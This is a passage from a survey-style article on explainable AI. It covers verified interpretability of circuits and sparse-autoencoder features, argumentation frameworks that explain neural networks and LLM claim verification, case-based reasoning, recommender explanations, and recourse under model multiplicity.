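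The method also needs a formal definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but for photos, researchers can usually only check answers against a labeled dataset.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a more complete interpretation of networks trained on group operations gave shorter proofs of better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

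People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build them from a *crosscoder*, which describes the activity in many layers with a single list of features. The resulting bounds are still too weak to guarantee anything about a whole model, but they are informative within a single layer. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same hidden unit. With a crosscoder trained to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. This training also made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's activity less accurate.

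### Circuits that hold for a range of inputs

Another way to shorten a description is to cover only inputs close to known examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for *circuits*, parts of a network that reproduce its output on some task. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it, for example with zeros. They usually do this on a sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on a slightly different input.

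Hadad and colleagues give the circuit and the full network the same input, and a verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance on any input within a given distance of the examples. Their program uses this check to apply the deletion method to the network's components instead of its input features.

The program can stop too early, because adding a component can break a circuit that worked without it. Take a toy network that outputs 1 if an odd number of these six parts equal 1:

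- v1 equals x2.
- v2 and v3 both equal x1.
- v4 and v5 both equal 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1.
- v6 is always 0.

The identical parts cancel, so the output is x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also outputs x2, and removing any one part breaks it. But removing both v2 and v3 leaves {v1}, which still outputs x2. Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring the circuit to work across a range of activity outside it. They prove that deletion then finds a minimal circuit if this range covers the inputs in question and allows any combination of activities from different parts. Under this stronger requirement, the duality between minimal explanations and hitting sets also has a counterpart for circuits.

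The table gives the results of the basic check with changing inputs. The components are single units in the MNIST network and filters, which detect small visual patterns, in the other networks.

| Dataset | Components, tested on samples | Share of these circuits that held nearby | Components, proved | Time per proved circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
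| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, because the program accepts only what the verifier has confirmed. They were only 2% to 26% larger than those tested only on samples, so in these networks a guarantee for nearby inputs required few extra components. Proving the circuits took much longer than testing on samples, which took less than a second.

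These are small vision networks, and the circuits only identify which filters matter. A reader still has to find out what each filter detects.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar test to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Earlier research had identified two of its attention heads, the components that assign attention weights, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and checked whether each head's strongest attention target stayed the same under tiny changes to the model's internal representation of the words. At the smallest change tested, the method certified that the target stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. The published description of the pair is therefore fragile even under changes far smaller than replacing a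 word, although the changed representations need not correspond to any real sentence.

### Features that stand in for a language model

Descriptions of large language models usually introduce new terms. Researchers train a *replacement network* to imitate one layer of the model using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs the layer's activity, and a *transcoder* imitates a computation within it. A second language model then names each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it. These names describe the original model only if the replacement network matches it.

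In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested replacement networks for five language models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose an ambiguous word in each, and replaced an earlier word with a synonym. They recorded the model's activity for the different versions and enclosed it in a box, which sets a lowest and highest value for each number in the activity. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20.

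The table shows the overlap in the worst layer, meaning the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. An overlap of 1 means no change.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
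| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed, and 0.70 means about 16 or 17. The 73% drop that Ladner and Althoff emphasize is for the GPT-2 autoencoder, the worst case for a single synonym.

These figures overstate how much a real synonym changes the features, because the box also contains combinations of activity that none of the sentences produced. One example replaces "someone" with "somebody" in a question about how someone could culture a sample. The search found a point in the box where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight, but that point was not the activity produced by the reworded sentence.

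A search can show only that the overlap can fall at least this far. To prove that a feature stays in the top 20, a verifier compares the feature's lowest possible activity in the box with the highest possible activity of every other feature. The feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach that lowest value. In layer 6 of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, even after retraining the autoencoder. The others may also stay in the top 20, but the test could not prove it.

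GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. A faithful replacement network should reflect such changes, so a low overlap in active features may be due to a fragile language model rather than a bad description. A replacement network that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap but explain nothing.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly, as the largest difference anywhere in the box between the replacement network's output and the activity it should reproduce. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the proven bound on this difference was typically below 1 in layer 1 but grew in later layers. The largest differences found by searching also grew, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the increase.

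Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the provable difference lowered it by about 90%, to a median of about 50. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, so the description became both shorter and more faithful across the box, but it lost some accuracy on the original sentences.

All these proofs treat each layer separately. To combine them, a verifier would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box of inputs assumed for the next. In layer 6 of GPT-2, that box was still about five times too small.

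## Argumentation as a form of explanation

Replacement networks describe a model by introducing new features. Researchers in *computational argumentation*, a branch of symbolic AI, instead describe a decision as a graph of considerations for and against it, and some use a network's own units as the nodes. They are motivated mainly by the claim that people often explain a decision by arguing for it. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) cites social scientists who recommend argumentative explanations for human audiences.

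### Arguments that attack one another

Phan Minh Dung introduced the basic model in 1995. An *abstract argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. Suppose an admissions committee has three arguments in front of it:

- a: We should admit this applicant, because the grades are good.
- b: The grades prove little, because the school sets its own exams.
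- c: An outside examiner has confirmed the grades.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another, so {a, c} is conflict-free and {a, b} is not. A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it also attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. {a} is not admissible because it does not attack b, and {b} is not admissible because it does not attack c. The admissible sets are {c}, {a, c} and the empty set.

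Many systems decide which arguments to accept by computing the *grounded extension*. They accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat with the arguments that remain. In the example, they accept c, reject b and then accept a, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. The grounded extension is a cautious choice. If b and c attacked each other, it would be empty because every argument would have an attacker, although {a, c} would still be admissible.

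The framework also gives an explanation as a short debate. A proponent puts forward *a*, an opponent replies with *b*, and the proponent wins with *c*.

### Strengths, supports and neural networks

Many decisions involve arguments of different weight. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* therefore adds a support relation and gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. A *gradual semantics* is a formula that turns base scores into final strengths.

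One common formula, DF-QuAD, combines the attackers' strengths into a single number, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and does the same for the supporters. If the supporters' number is higher, the argument's strength rises from its base score toward 1, by a fraction of the distance equal to the difference between the two numbers. If the attackers' number is higher, it falls toward 0 in the same way. An argument with a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.6 ends up at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

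Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, uses a different formula, in which each attack or support also has a weight:

> strength = σ( ln(β / (1 − β)) + the sum of weight × strength over all attackers and supporters )

Here β is the base score, attacks have negative weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the supporter of strength 0.8 has a weight of 2 and the attacker of strength 0.6 has a weight of −1. With a base score of 0.5, the logarithm is 0, so the sum is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0 and the resulting strength is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73.

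A sigmoid unit in a neural network does exactly this calculation, with the logarithm as its constant, which is called the bias. The translation is therefore direct:

| In the network | In the framework |
| --- | --- |
| unit | argument |
| positive weight | support |
| negative weight | attack |
| bias b | base score σ(b) |
| activation | strength |

A feed-forward network's units form layers without cycles, so one pass from the inputs to the output gives each argument a final strength exactly equal to its unit's activation. In a framework with cycles, the strengths may never converge.

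Potyka also checked this semantics against 14 properties that researchers had proposed for a reasonable debate. For example, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out, and enough strong attackers should be able to bring any argument's strength close to 0. The network formula has all 14 properties, except that an argument's strength can never change if its base score is exactly 0 or 1. DF-QuAD does worse, although it was designed for argumentation. If an argument has an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1, its strength stays at the base score no matter what other attackers or supporters it has.

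The translation is exact but does not make the network smaller. A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output becomes a debate with 231 arguments and 13,100 attacks and supports. Potyka acknowledges that such networks remain difficult to understand because they are large and dense.

### Merging similar units

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) aims to produce a smaller argumentation framework that is faithful to the network's computation. It keeps the network's layers, but groups the hidden units in each layer that have similar activations and replaces each group with one unit. The new unit's bias and incoming weights are the averages of the group's, and its outgoing weights are the sums of the group's. The method then translates the smaller network into an argumentation framework.

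For example, two hidden units might have activations of 0.70 and 0.74. The first supports the output with a weight of 3, and the second attacks it with a weight of 1. Together they contribute 3 × 0.70 − 0.74 = 1.36. A merged unit with an activation of about 0.72 and a weight of 3 − 1 = 2 contributes 1.44, which is close to 1.36. But the framework now shows a single supporter and no attack.

Merging errors can also build up from layer to layer. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, point out that SpArX groups the units of every layer by their activations in the original network, even though merging the earlier layers slightly changes the values they pass forward. They instead recompute the activations after merging each layer and before grouping the next. In tests on breast-cancer data with networks of 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers, this lowered the error for every size. With 20 layers of 100 units,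 the squared error in the output fell by about 21%, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, but the error in the hidden activations fell by only 6%.

A small output error after merging does not guarantee that the same arguments and relations still have the most influence on the output. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, scored how much each argument, attack and support influences the output. They compared the ten highest scores before and after merging. The table gives the share of the original top ten that remained in the top ten.

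| Dataset | Arguments, 20% merging | Arguments, 80% merging | Attacks and supports, 20% merging | Attacks and supports, 80% merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Merging preserves most of the important arguments, but even light merging loses most of the important attacks and supports. (The figures at 80% may be higher partly because fewer edges remain, which makes it easier to stay in the top ten.) Peacock and colleagues had to test the edges on very small networks, with at most ten units per layer, because the scores take so long to compute. Losing attacks and supports is a particular problem for SpArX, because they distinguish a debate from a list of important units.

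### Deep argumentative explanations

Another way to get a small debate is to show only part of the network. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, do this in three steps:

1. They choose which layers to include, and treat units or groups of units in them as nodes.
2. They turn influences between nodes into attacks and supports, and give each argument a strength calculated from the network.
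3. They show the user only the strongest arguments, with a picture or some text to represent each one.

One of their networks sorts news articles into four topics. It takes 150 words as input, passes them through 20 filters that respond to short phrases, and computes a probability for each topic. Albini and colleagues find the attacks and supports with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the output score among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs. A positive share is a support and a negative one is an attack. The framework for one article had 73 arguments, but the user sees only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most.

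The method is fast compared with a solver. Once the pictures are ready, an explanation takes from under a millisecond for a small tabular network to 4.35 seconds for VGG16, a large image classifier. The full framework for one image had almost 1.5 million arguments, but the user sees only eight of the 512 filters in the layer that Albini and colleagues selected.

To test fidelity, Albini and colleagues looked at pairs of similar inputs with similar outputs. The hidden activations still differed by 19% to 41% on average, so a network can reach almost the same answer in different ways. An explanation that mentions only inputs and outputs would miss this. The strengths in the deep explanations varied along with the activations, and when the researchers kept only pairs with similar activations, the differences between the explanations shrank by 32% to 56%. This result is reassuring, but the test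 is not very demanding because the strengths are calculated from the activations. A harder test would switch off the arguments shown in an explanation and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

They also ran an experiment with 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, few of whom knew anything about machine learning:

- Shown a filter's word cloud, participants chose a topic that the filter strongly supports in 97% of answers.
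- Asked which of four phrases best matched a cloud, they were right 65.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing.
- Shown only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, without the article, they named the right topic in over 80% of cases.

Participants also rated the explanations as giving more insight into the network than those of LIME and SHAP. They trusted the explanations more than SHAP's, but the difference in trust between these explanations and LIME's was not statistically significant.

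These results show that people can read the diagrams. However, Albini and colleagues used only articles that the network classified with a probability above 0.95, because a strange explanation of an uncertain prediction might result from a flaw in the network rather than in the explanation method. This is sensible for testing readability, but it excludes many of the predictions that someone would want to dispute. Higher trust may not be a benefit either, unless people trust the network more when it is right than when it is wrong.

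### What there is to dispute in a neuron

It is plausible that people explain by arguing, and research on both reasoning and conversation supports this. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who interpret human reasoning as argumentative. But people argue with statements, which can be true or false, and a hidden unit is not a statement. Someone who learns that unit 7 attacks the output with a strength of 0.6 therefore cannot reply that unit 7 is wrong.

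Defenders can answer with Dung's own definition, which Potyka adopts. Under this definition, only an argument's relations to other arguments matter, not its content. Albini and colleagues accept that anything that attacks or supports something can therefore be an argument, and they note that Dung counted strategies in games as arguments.

This makes the terminology legitimate, but calling something an "argument" implies little. Dung's theory determines which arguments someone can accept together, given the attacks, but not whether an attack is a good objection. In the admissions example, a reader can judge whether an outside examiner's opinion answers the doubt about the grades, whereas in a network "attack" means only that a weight is negative. The properties of a reasonable debate do not show that these attacks are good objections, because those properties follow from the sigmoid formula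 and hold even for a network with random weights.

The base score also loses its ordinary meaning. In a debate, it represents an argument's prior strength, which is how convincing the argument is on its own. Kim and Lee admit that a network's base scores are not prior strengths. These scores come from biases, which training adjusts together with all the weights.

Albini and colleagues add word clouds because they consider the arguments for hidden units to be basically "black-boxes" to users. The clouds supply some content, but somebody has to check that each one describes its unit correctly, just as with names for concepts. The framework itself contributes the signs and sizes of the influences, which are useful but also appear in a plain diagram of the network.

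A user can also dispute a network's output by changing its weights. Peacock and colleagues computed the weights that would bring an output to the user's desired value in the merged framework, then spread each change over the original connections in the full network. The full network's output moved in the right direction in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of merging, but reached the desired value in only 2% to 21%. Even a successful change would also affect the outputs for every other input, which someone disputing a single decision rarely wants.

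### Arguing from past cases

The objection has much less force if the arguments are things people already argue about, such as earlier decisions. Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed a classifier of this kind in 2016, inspired by legal reasoning. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024) and several other papers build on it. In its simplest form, each past case is a set of features with an outcome, and it works as follows:

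1. There is a default outcome, represented by a case with no features.
2. A past case attacks a less specific case with the opposite outcome, because it is an exception to it. If several exceptions could attack the same case, only those that differ least from it do.
3. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, because that past case is irrelevant.
4. The new case gets the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded extension, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

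Suppose a classifier for university admissions rejects applicants by default. The university once admitted an applicant with good grades, and once rejected one with good grades and a forged reference. A new applicant has good grades and applied late. The forged-reference case is irrelevant to this applicant, so the new case attacks it. No other case attacks the earlier admission, so that admission defeats the default and the classifier admits the new applicant.

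Adding a third past case, a rejected applicant with good grades and a late application, reverses the outcome. This case attacks the earlier admission and is not itself attacked, so the default stands and the new applicant is rejected. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives a legal example in which one added case has the same effect. Lawyers would find this normal, but it means that a single wrongly recorded case can reverse a decision.

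The debate is the classifier here, so it explains the decision exactly, without any translation or merging. The applicant can also respond to the explanation, for instance by arguing that the university decided the third case wrongly or that the case differed in some important respect. Researchers have used versions of the method to predict and explain whether bills pass the UK Parliament, according to *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021).

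Some past cases never take part in any debate. For example, if the university had also admitted someone with good grades and work experience, that case would attack nothing, because the admission for good grades alone is closer to the default. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) calls such cases "spikes" and includes them in the debate by letting cases with the same outcome support one another.

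The larger limitation is that somebody has to describe each case by its features. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) takes these features from the tests in a decision tree and applies the method to decisions about welfare eligibility. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) uses a neural network to pick out the objects in an image, and *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models for cases not broken down into factors. When a network describes the case, the debate explains only what happens afterwards, and any mistake in the description enters the debate as a fact.

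### Language models that supply the arguments

Language models can write arguments in ordinary sentences, so the nodes have content from the start. Freedman and colleagues use this to judge whether a claim is true. The language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and optionally for and against those arguments, then gives each argument a base score. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system classifies the claim as true if this is above 0.5.

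One of the paper's examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model wrote one supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, with a score of 0.85, and one attacking argument, about the lack of precise historical records, with a score of 0.70. If the claim itself starts at 0.5, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the answer is "true". The paper's illustration gives 0.75, which would require the claim to start at about 0.71. In that case, most of the confidence would come from the starting score rather than the arguments.

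A user can contest the answer by changing the framework. Someone who thinks that controversy is weak evidence of a ban can lower the supporting argument to 0.4. The claim then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 and the answer becomes "false". A user who asks a chatbot to reconsider cannot predict the result in this way. Freedman and colleagues write that changing the framework like this will have a measurable effect on the output. This is usually right, but Potyka found a weakness in DF-QuAD. If one argument on each side has the full strength of 1, changing any of the others has no effect.

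The framework explains exactly how the scores lead to the answer, but not why the language model wrote those arguments or gave one of them 0.85. In an example from *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini scored a set of arguments about a claim on college attendance in the United States, and the resulting framework correctly classified the claim as true, with a strength of 0.837. When the same model reasoned about the claim step by step, it answered "false". The framework therefore explains the whole system's verdict, which can differ from the answer the language model would give by itself.

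Freedman and colleagues found that their method was about as accurate as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step, so its benefit was in explanation. Ng and colleagues improved accuracy by combining arguments from three small models, merging those with similar meanings and having GPT-4o mini score the result. On three datasets with 500 test claims each, they report that this significantly outperformed the single models, GPT-4o mini alone, a majority vote of separate argument trees, and free debate between models. However, the scorer was a stronger model than those that wrote the arguments, and all the models are weak by 2026 standards. With a model good enough to judge the claim directly, the debate might add only the ability to contest the result.

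Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make the debates easier to use and correct. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) is a public website where people can inspect a model's arguments and contest its mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds "uncertain" as a third answer. Dejl, Williams and Toni (*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, 2026) object that correcting one debate does not stop the system from repeating the mistake in the next. They build one general framework for each available option, such as a treatment for a brain tumor, and apply it to individual cases, so a correction to the framework carries over to every later case that uses it.

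Language models also make mistakes when building the graph, such as connecting arguments incorrectly, so developers usually ask another language model to review the result. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) reports a test in which structural defects were inserted into human-annotated graphs. A language model could detect such defects, but the paper concludes that fixed, rule-based checks are still worth running first. These checks can confirm that every argument connects to the claim, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is good. The paper proposes using solvers and language models after the rule-based checks, and leaving to people whatever none of these can decide.

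## Recommender systems and decision support

Film recommendation is a convenient place to test argumentative explanations because most people can say whether they like an actor, while nobody can judge a network's hidden unit in this way. Medical and credit decisions are harder because mistakes are more serious and the person affected is not the final authority on the right answer.

### Actors and genres as arguments

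Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, in *Argumentation-Based Recommendations*, introduced the *aspect-item framework* in 2018. The items are films, and the aspects are their actors, directors and genres. Users rate some films, and possibly some aspects, from −1 to 1, and the system predicts the missing ratings. Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, revised the calculation. Their version has three steps:

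1. Rate each aspect of the film. If the user has not rated it directly, take the average of the user's ratings for films that have it. Similar users' ratings stand in for films this user has not rated, but they count for less.
2. Average the aspect ratings within each type, which gives one number for the actors, one for the directors and one for the genres.
3. Take the weighted average of these numbers, with weights for how much each type matters to the user.

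An aspect with a positive rating supports the film, and one with a negative rating attacks it. Films support or attack their aspects in the same way.

In the 2020 paper's example, a user has given *My Fair Lady* a 1, *The Birds* a 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* a −0.8. The system has to predict a rating for *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, which has three aspects in the example:

- Audrey Hepburn gets 1, because the only rated film with her is *My Fair Lady*.
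- Drama gets 0.2, the average of all three films.
- Romance gets −0.8, because the only rated film in that genre is *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg*.

The two genres average −0.3. With a weight of 0.5 for actors and 0.8 for genres, the prediction is

> (0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.3)) / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.2.

This is positive, so the system recommends the film. The explanation in words is that the user would like the film because of its actors, and that the system inferred from the rating for *My Fair Lady* that the user likes Audrey Hepburn.

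A user who disagrees can reply to any part of this. The paper leaves the size of each correction open, so the amounts in this table are only examples:

| Reply | Correction | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actors matter little to me | weight of actors from 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.16 |
| I dislike Audrey Hepburn | her rating from 1 to −0.5 | −0.38 |
| I dislike *My Fair Lady* | its rating from 1 to −0.5 | −0.53 |

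The last reply has the largest effect because it lowers the ratings for both Hepburn and drama. Rago and colleagues prove that lowering an aspect's rating lowers the prediction for every unrated film with that aspect, so corrections also affect other films.

Rago and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that recommendations will improve with time, but the proofs establish only the direction of each change, not that the new predictions are closer to the user's taste. For example, someone who dislikes *My Fair Lady* only for its songs would now see fewer Hepburn films and fewer dramas. The researchers did not test whether feedback helps and left that experiment for future work.

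### Accuracy and the first user tests

The 2018 paper reported that 93% to 95% of predictions were correct, against 83% to 88% for six standard methods. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one star of the user's rating on a five-star scale. This is a lenient test, since a prediction of four stars counts as correct for any film the user rated three, four or five.

The advantage disappeared when the 2020 paper split the data differently. SVD, the most accurate standard method in that comparison, is a form of *matrix factorization*. It represents each user and each film as a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

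| Dataset | 2018 version | 2020 version | SVD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix, 528 films | 77% | 86% | 88% |
| MovieLens 100K | not tested | 84% | 87% |
| MovieLens, development set | not tested | 77% | 82% |

Explanations of this kind therefore cost a few percentage points of accuracy compared with the best method.

For the user study, Rago and colleagues recruited 75 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and predicted which films each would like or dislike. The 51 participants who disagreed with a prediction and gave usable answers saw explanations of it as a table, a text or a dialogue. Before and after the first explanation, they chose from nine descriptions of how the system works. Significantly more chose the correct description afterward, whatever the format, although they did not feel they understood the system any better.

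Participants' trust in the system also rose significantly. This result is awkward because they saw an explanation only when the system had just misjudged their taste. The study also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the argumentative structure from that of receiving any explanation.

Participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and the text to the dialogue. Some said they wanted all the information up front. A later paper by the same group, *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (2021), found that users generally preferred more information but that their tastes varied. Interactivity did better in a study of hotel recommendations, *Effects of Interactivity and Presentation on Review-Based Explanations for Recommendations*, where it improved users' ratings of explanation quality. That study also measured people's opinions of explanations,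 which can differ from what they learn from them.

### Arguments with learned strengths

Matrix factorization predicts well, but the numbers it learns have no stated meaning. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *When factorization meets argumentation*, keep these lists of numbers but attach them to things a user can recognize. Each user, aspect and type of aspect has its own list. Matching a user's list with an aspect's list gives the user's rating for that aspect, and matching it with a type's list gives that type's importance. The final prediction is again a weighted average over the types.

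The user's list also changes with context, such as who the user is with. Horror can support a film when the user is alone but attack it when children are watching.

The table gives prediction errors for restaurant and bar ratings on Yelp and for records of app use from Frappé, an app recommender. Lower values are better, and large errors count most.

| Model | Yelp | Frappé |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aspect-item framework | 1.3978 | 1.1711 |
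| Matrix factorization | 1.1809 | 0.8761 |
| Neural network with context | 1.1098 | 0.5599 |
| Zhong and Negre, without context | 1.1434 | 0.6950 |
| Zhong and Negre, with context | 1.1033 | 0.5154 |
| The same, with equal importance for every type | 1.1035 | 0.5254 |

The improvement over the aspect-item framework is large, but the lead over the neural network on Yelp is small. Zhong and Negre had to choose that network's settings themselves because its developers had not released the details.

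On Yelp, replacing each user's personal weights with equal ones changed the error by only 0.0002 (last two rows). The model's accuracy would therefore give almost no support to an explanation such as "location matters more to you than price", even if the explanation described the model's weights correctly. Zhong and Negre have not yet tested their explanations on users.

They also propose explanations that compare two films, for example that one was recommended over another because the user prefers action and the second is a drama. Their algorithm compares the recommended film with the one that has the lowest predicted rating, although a user is more likely to wonder about the runner-up.

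### Whether the stated reason produced the recommendation

In the aspect-item framework, the stated reason is part of the calculation. If the user in the example had been neutral about Audrey Hepburn, the prediction would have been −0.18 and the system would not have recommended the film. The explanation still leaves out the supporting argument from drama and the attack from romance. Čyras and colleagues classify these explanations as approximate because the argument graph does not fully represent the recommender.

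An explanation can accurately describe how the system reached a recommendation but be wrong about the user's tastes. Someone may love *My Fair Lady* for Rex Harrison, but the system will infer that they like Audrey Hepburn too. The user can at least see where the inference came from and correct it.

When the strengths are learned, the arithmetic is just as transparent, since each aspect adds a definite amount to the prediction. But "you like this director" can no longer be traced to any film the user has rated. Training fits only the total for each film, so if a director always works with the same star, the data cannot determine how much of the user's liking belongs to each. Which of them the explanation names then depends on how the model happened to divide it.

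Older systems used handwritten rules, such as that a user may like a film with a favorite actor. In one example that Čyras and colleagues reproduce, a recommender does not suggest *Hulk* to a user named Ana because an undefeated argument against the film attacks the argument for it. The rules produce the recommendation, so the reasons given for it are always the ones the system used, but somebody has to write the rules.

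A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links, for example that Mike Newell directed a *Harry Potter* film. A recommender can explain a suggestion with a path through the graph, such as "you liked this film, and its director also made that one." How much such a path explains depends on how the system uses it. *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian et al., 2019) trains a program to walk from the user to an item one link at a time. The path shows how the program reached the item, but the reason it chose those links over others lies in a neural network's weights. Other systems combine information from many links into one score and then display the path with the highest weight. Every link in that path may be true, but removing the path might not change the recommendation.

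### Treatments that conflict

A patient with several illnesses falls under several clinical guidelines, each usually written for one illness. Suppose one guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller for arthritis, and another advises against it because it can raise blood pressure. Treated as arguments, the two recommendations attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither, and the doctor gets no guidance on whether to prescribe the painkiller.

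*Assumption-based argumentation with preferences and goals for patient-centric reasoning with interacting clinical guidelines* (Čyras, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) resolves conflicts between clinical guidelines by taking into account the patient's condition, preferences and ranked goals. If controlling blood pressure ranks above relieving pain, the argument for the painkiller is defeated. The explanation includes both guidelines and the ranking used to choose between them, so a patient who would rather accept the risk can see that the ranking is what to dispute.

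Toniolo, Bowles and colleagues (2020) combine argumentation with an SMT solver. According to Zhong and Negre, the system recommends treatment for patients with several chronic conditions, justifies its choices with the solver and explains them to patients in a dialogue.

Both approaches depend on a complete list of known interactions. If nobody has recorded that two drugs interact, no argument attacks the combination, and the dialogue will present it as no less justified than any other.

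### What a refused applicant could change

*Recourse* is a way for people to reverse an unfavorable decision. Contrastive explanations and counterfactuals provide recourse only if the person can act on them, so a lender should exclude changes such as becoming younger from its explanations.

Advice can also fail because another equally good model would have decided differently. Neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank with three models, two of which reject an applicant. A majority vote rejects the loan, but a change that reverses one model's rejection may not reverse the other's.

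Their method chooses the decision and the advice together:

1. Each model provides its decision and a counterfactual, an altered application that it would decide the other way.
2. Models with different decisions attack each other. A model supports its own counterfactual, and it conflicts with any counterfactual from an agreeing model that does not work on it.
3. The largest group of arguments that is acceptable together determines the decision, and its counterfactuals become the advice.

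Jiang and colleagues trained 150 small neural networks on each of three datasets, two about lending and one about re-arrest, and drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 networks. When they took a majority vote and kept every counterfactual from the winning side, at least one almost always failed on another network on that side. When they kept only the counterfactuals that worked on every network on that side, up to 70% of people got none. The argumentative method always produced some, and they worked on every network in the chosen group.

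The chosen group need not be the majority. Suppose three models reject a loan applicant and each one's counterfactual fails on the other two, while two models accept the applicant and have compatible counterfactuals. The largest acceptable group is then the pair, so the applicant gets the loan because the three rejecting models have incompatible counterfactuals. That incompatibility does not seem to be a reason to favor the applicant.

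This had little effect on accuracy for two of the datasets. On the credit-risk data with 30 models, accuracy fell from 70.9% with a majority vote to 68.2%. Giving priority to more accurate models raised it to 71.0%, but Jiang and colleagues ranked the models by their accuracy on the same test cases, which favors this variant.

### The case for contestable decisions

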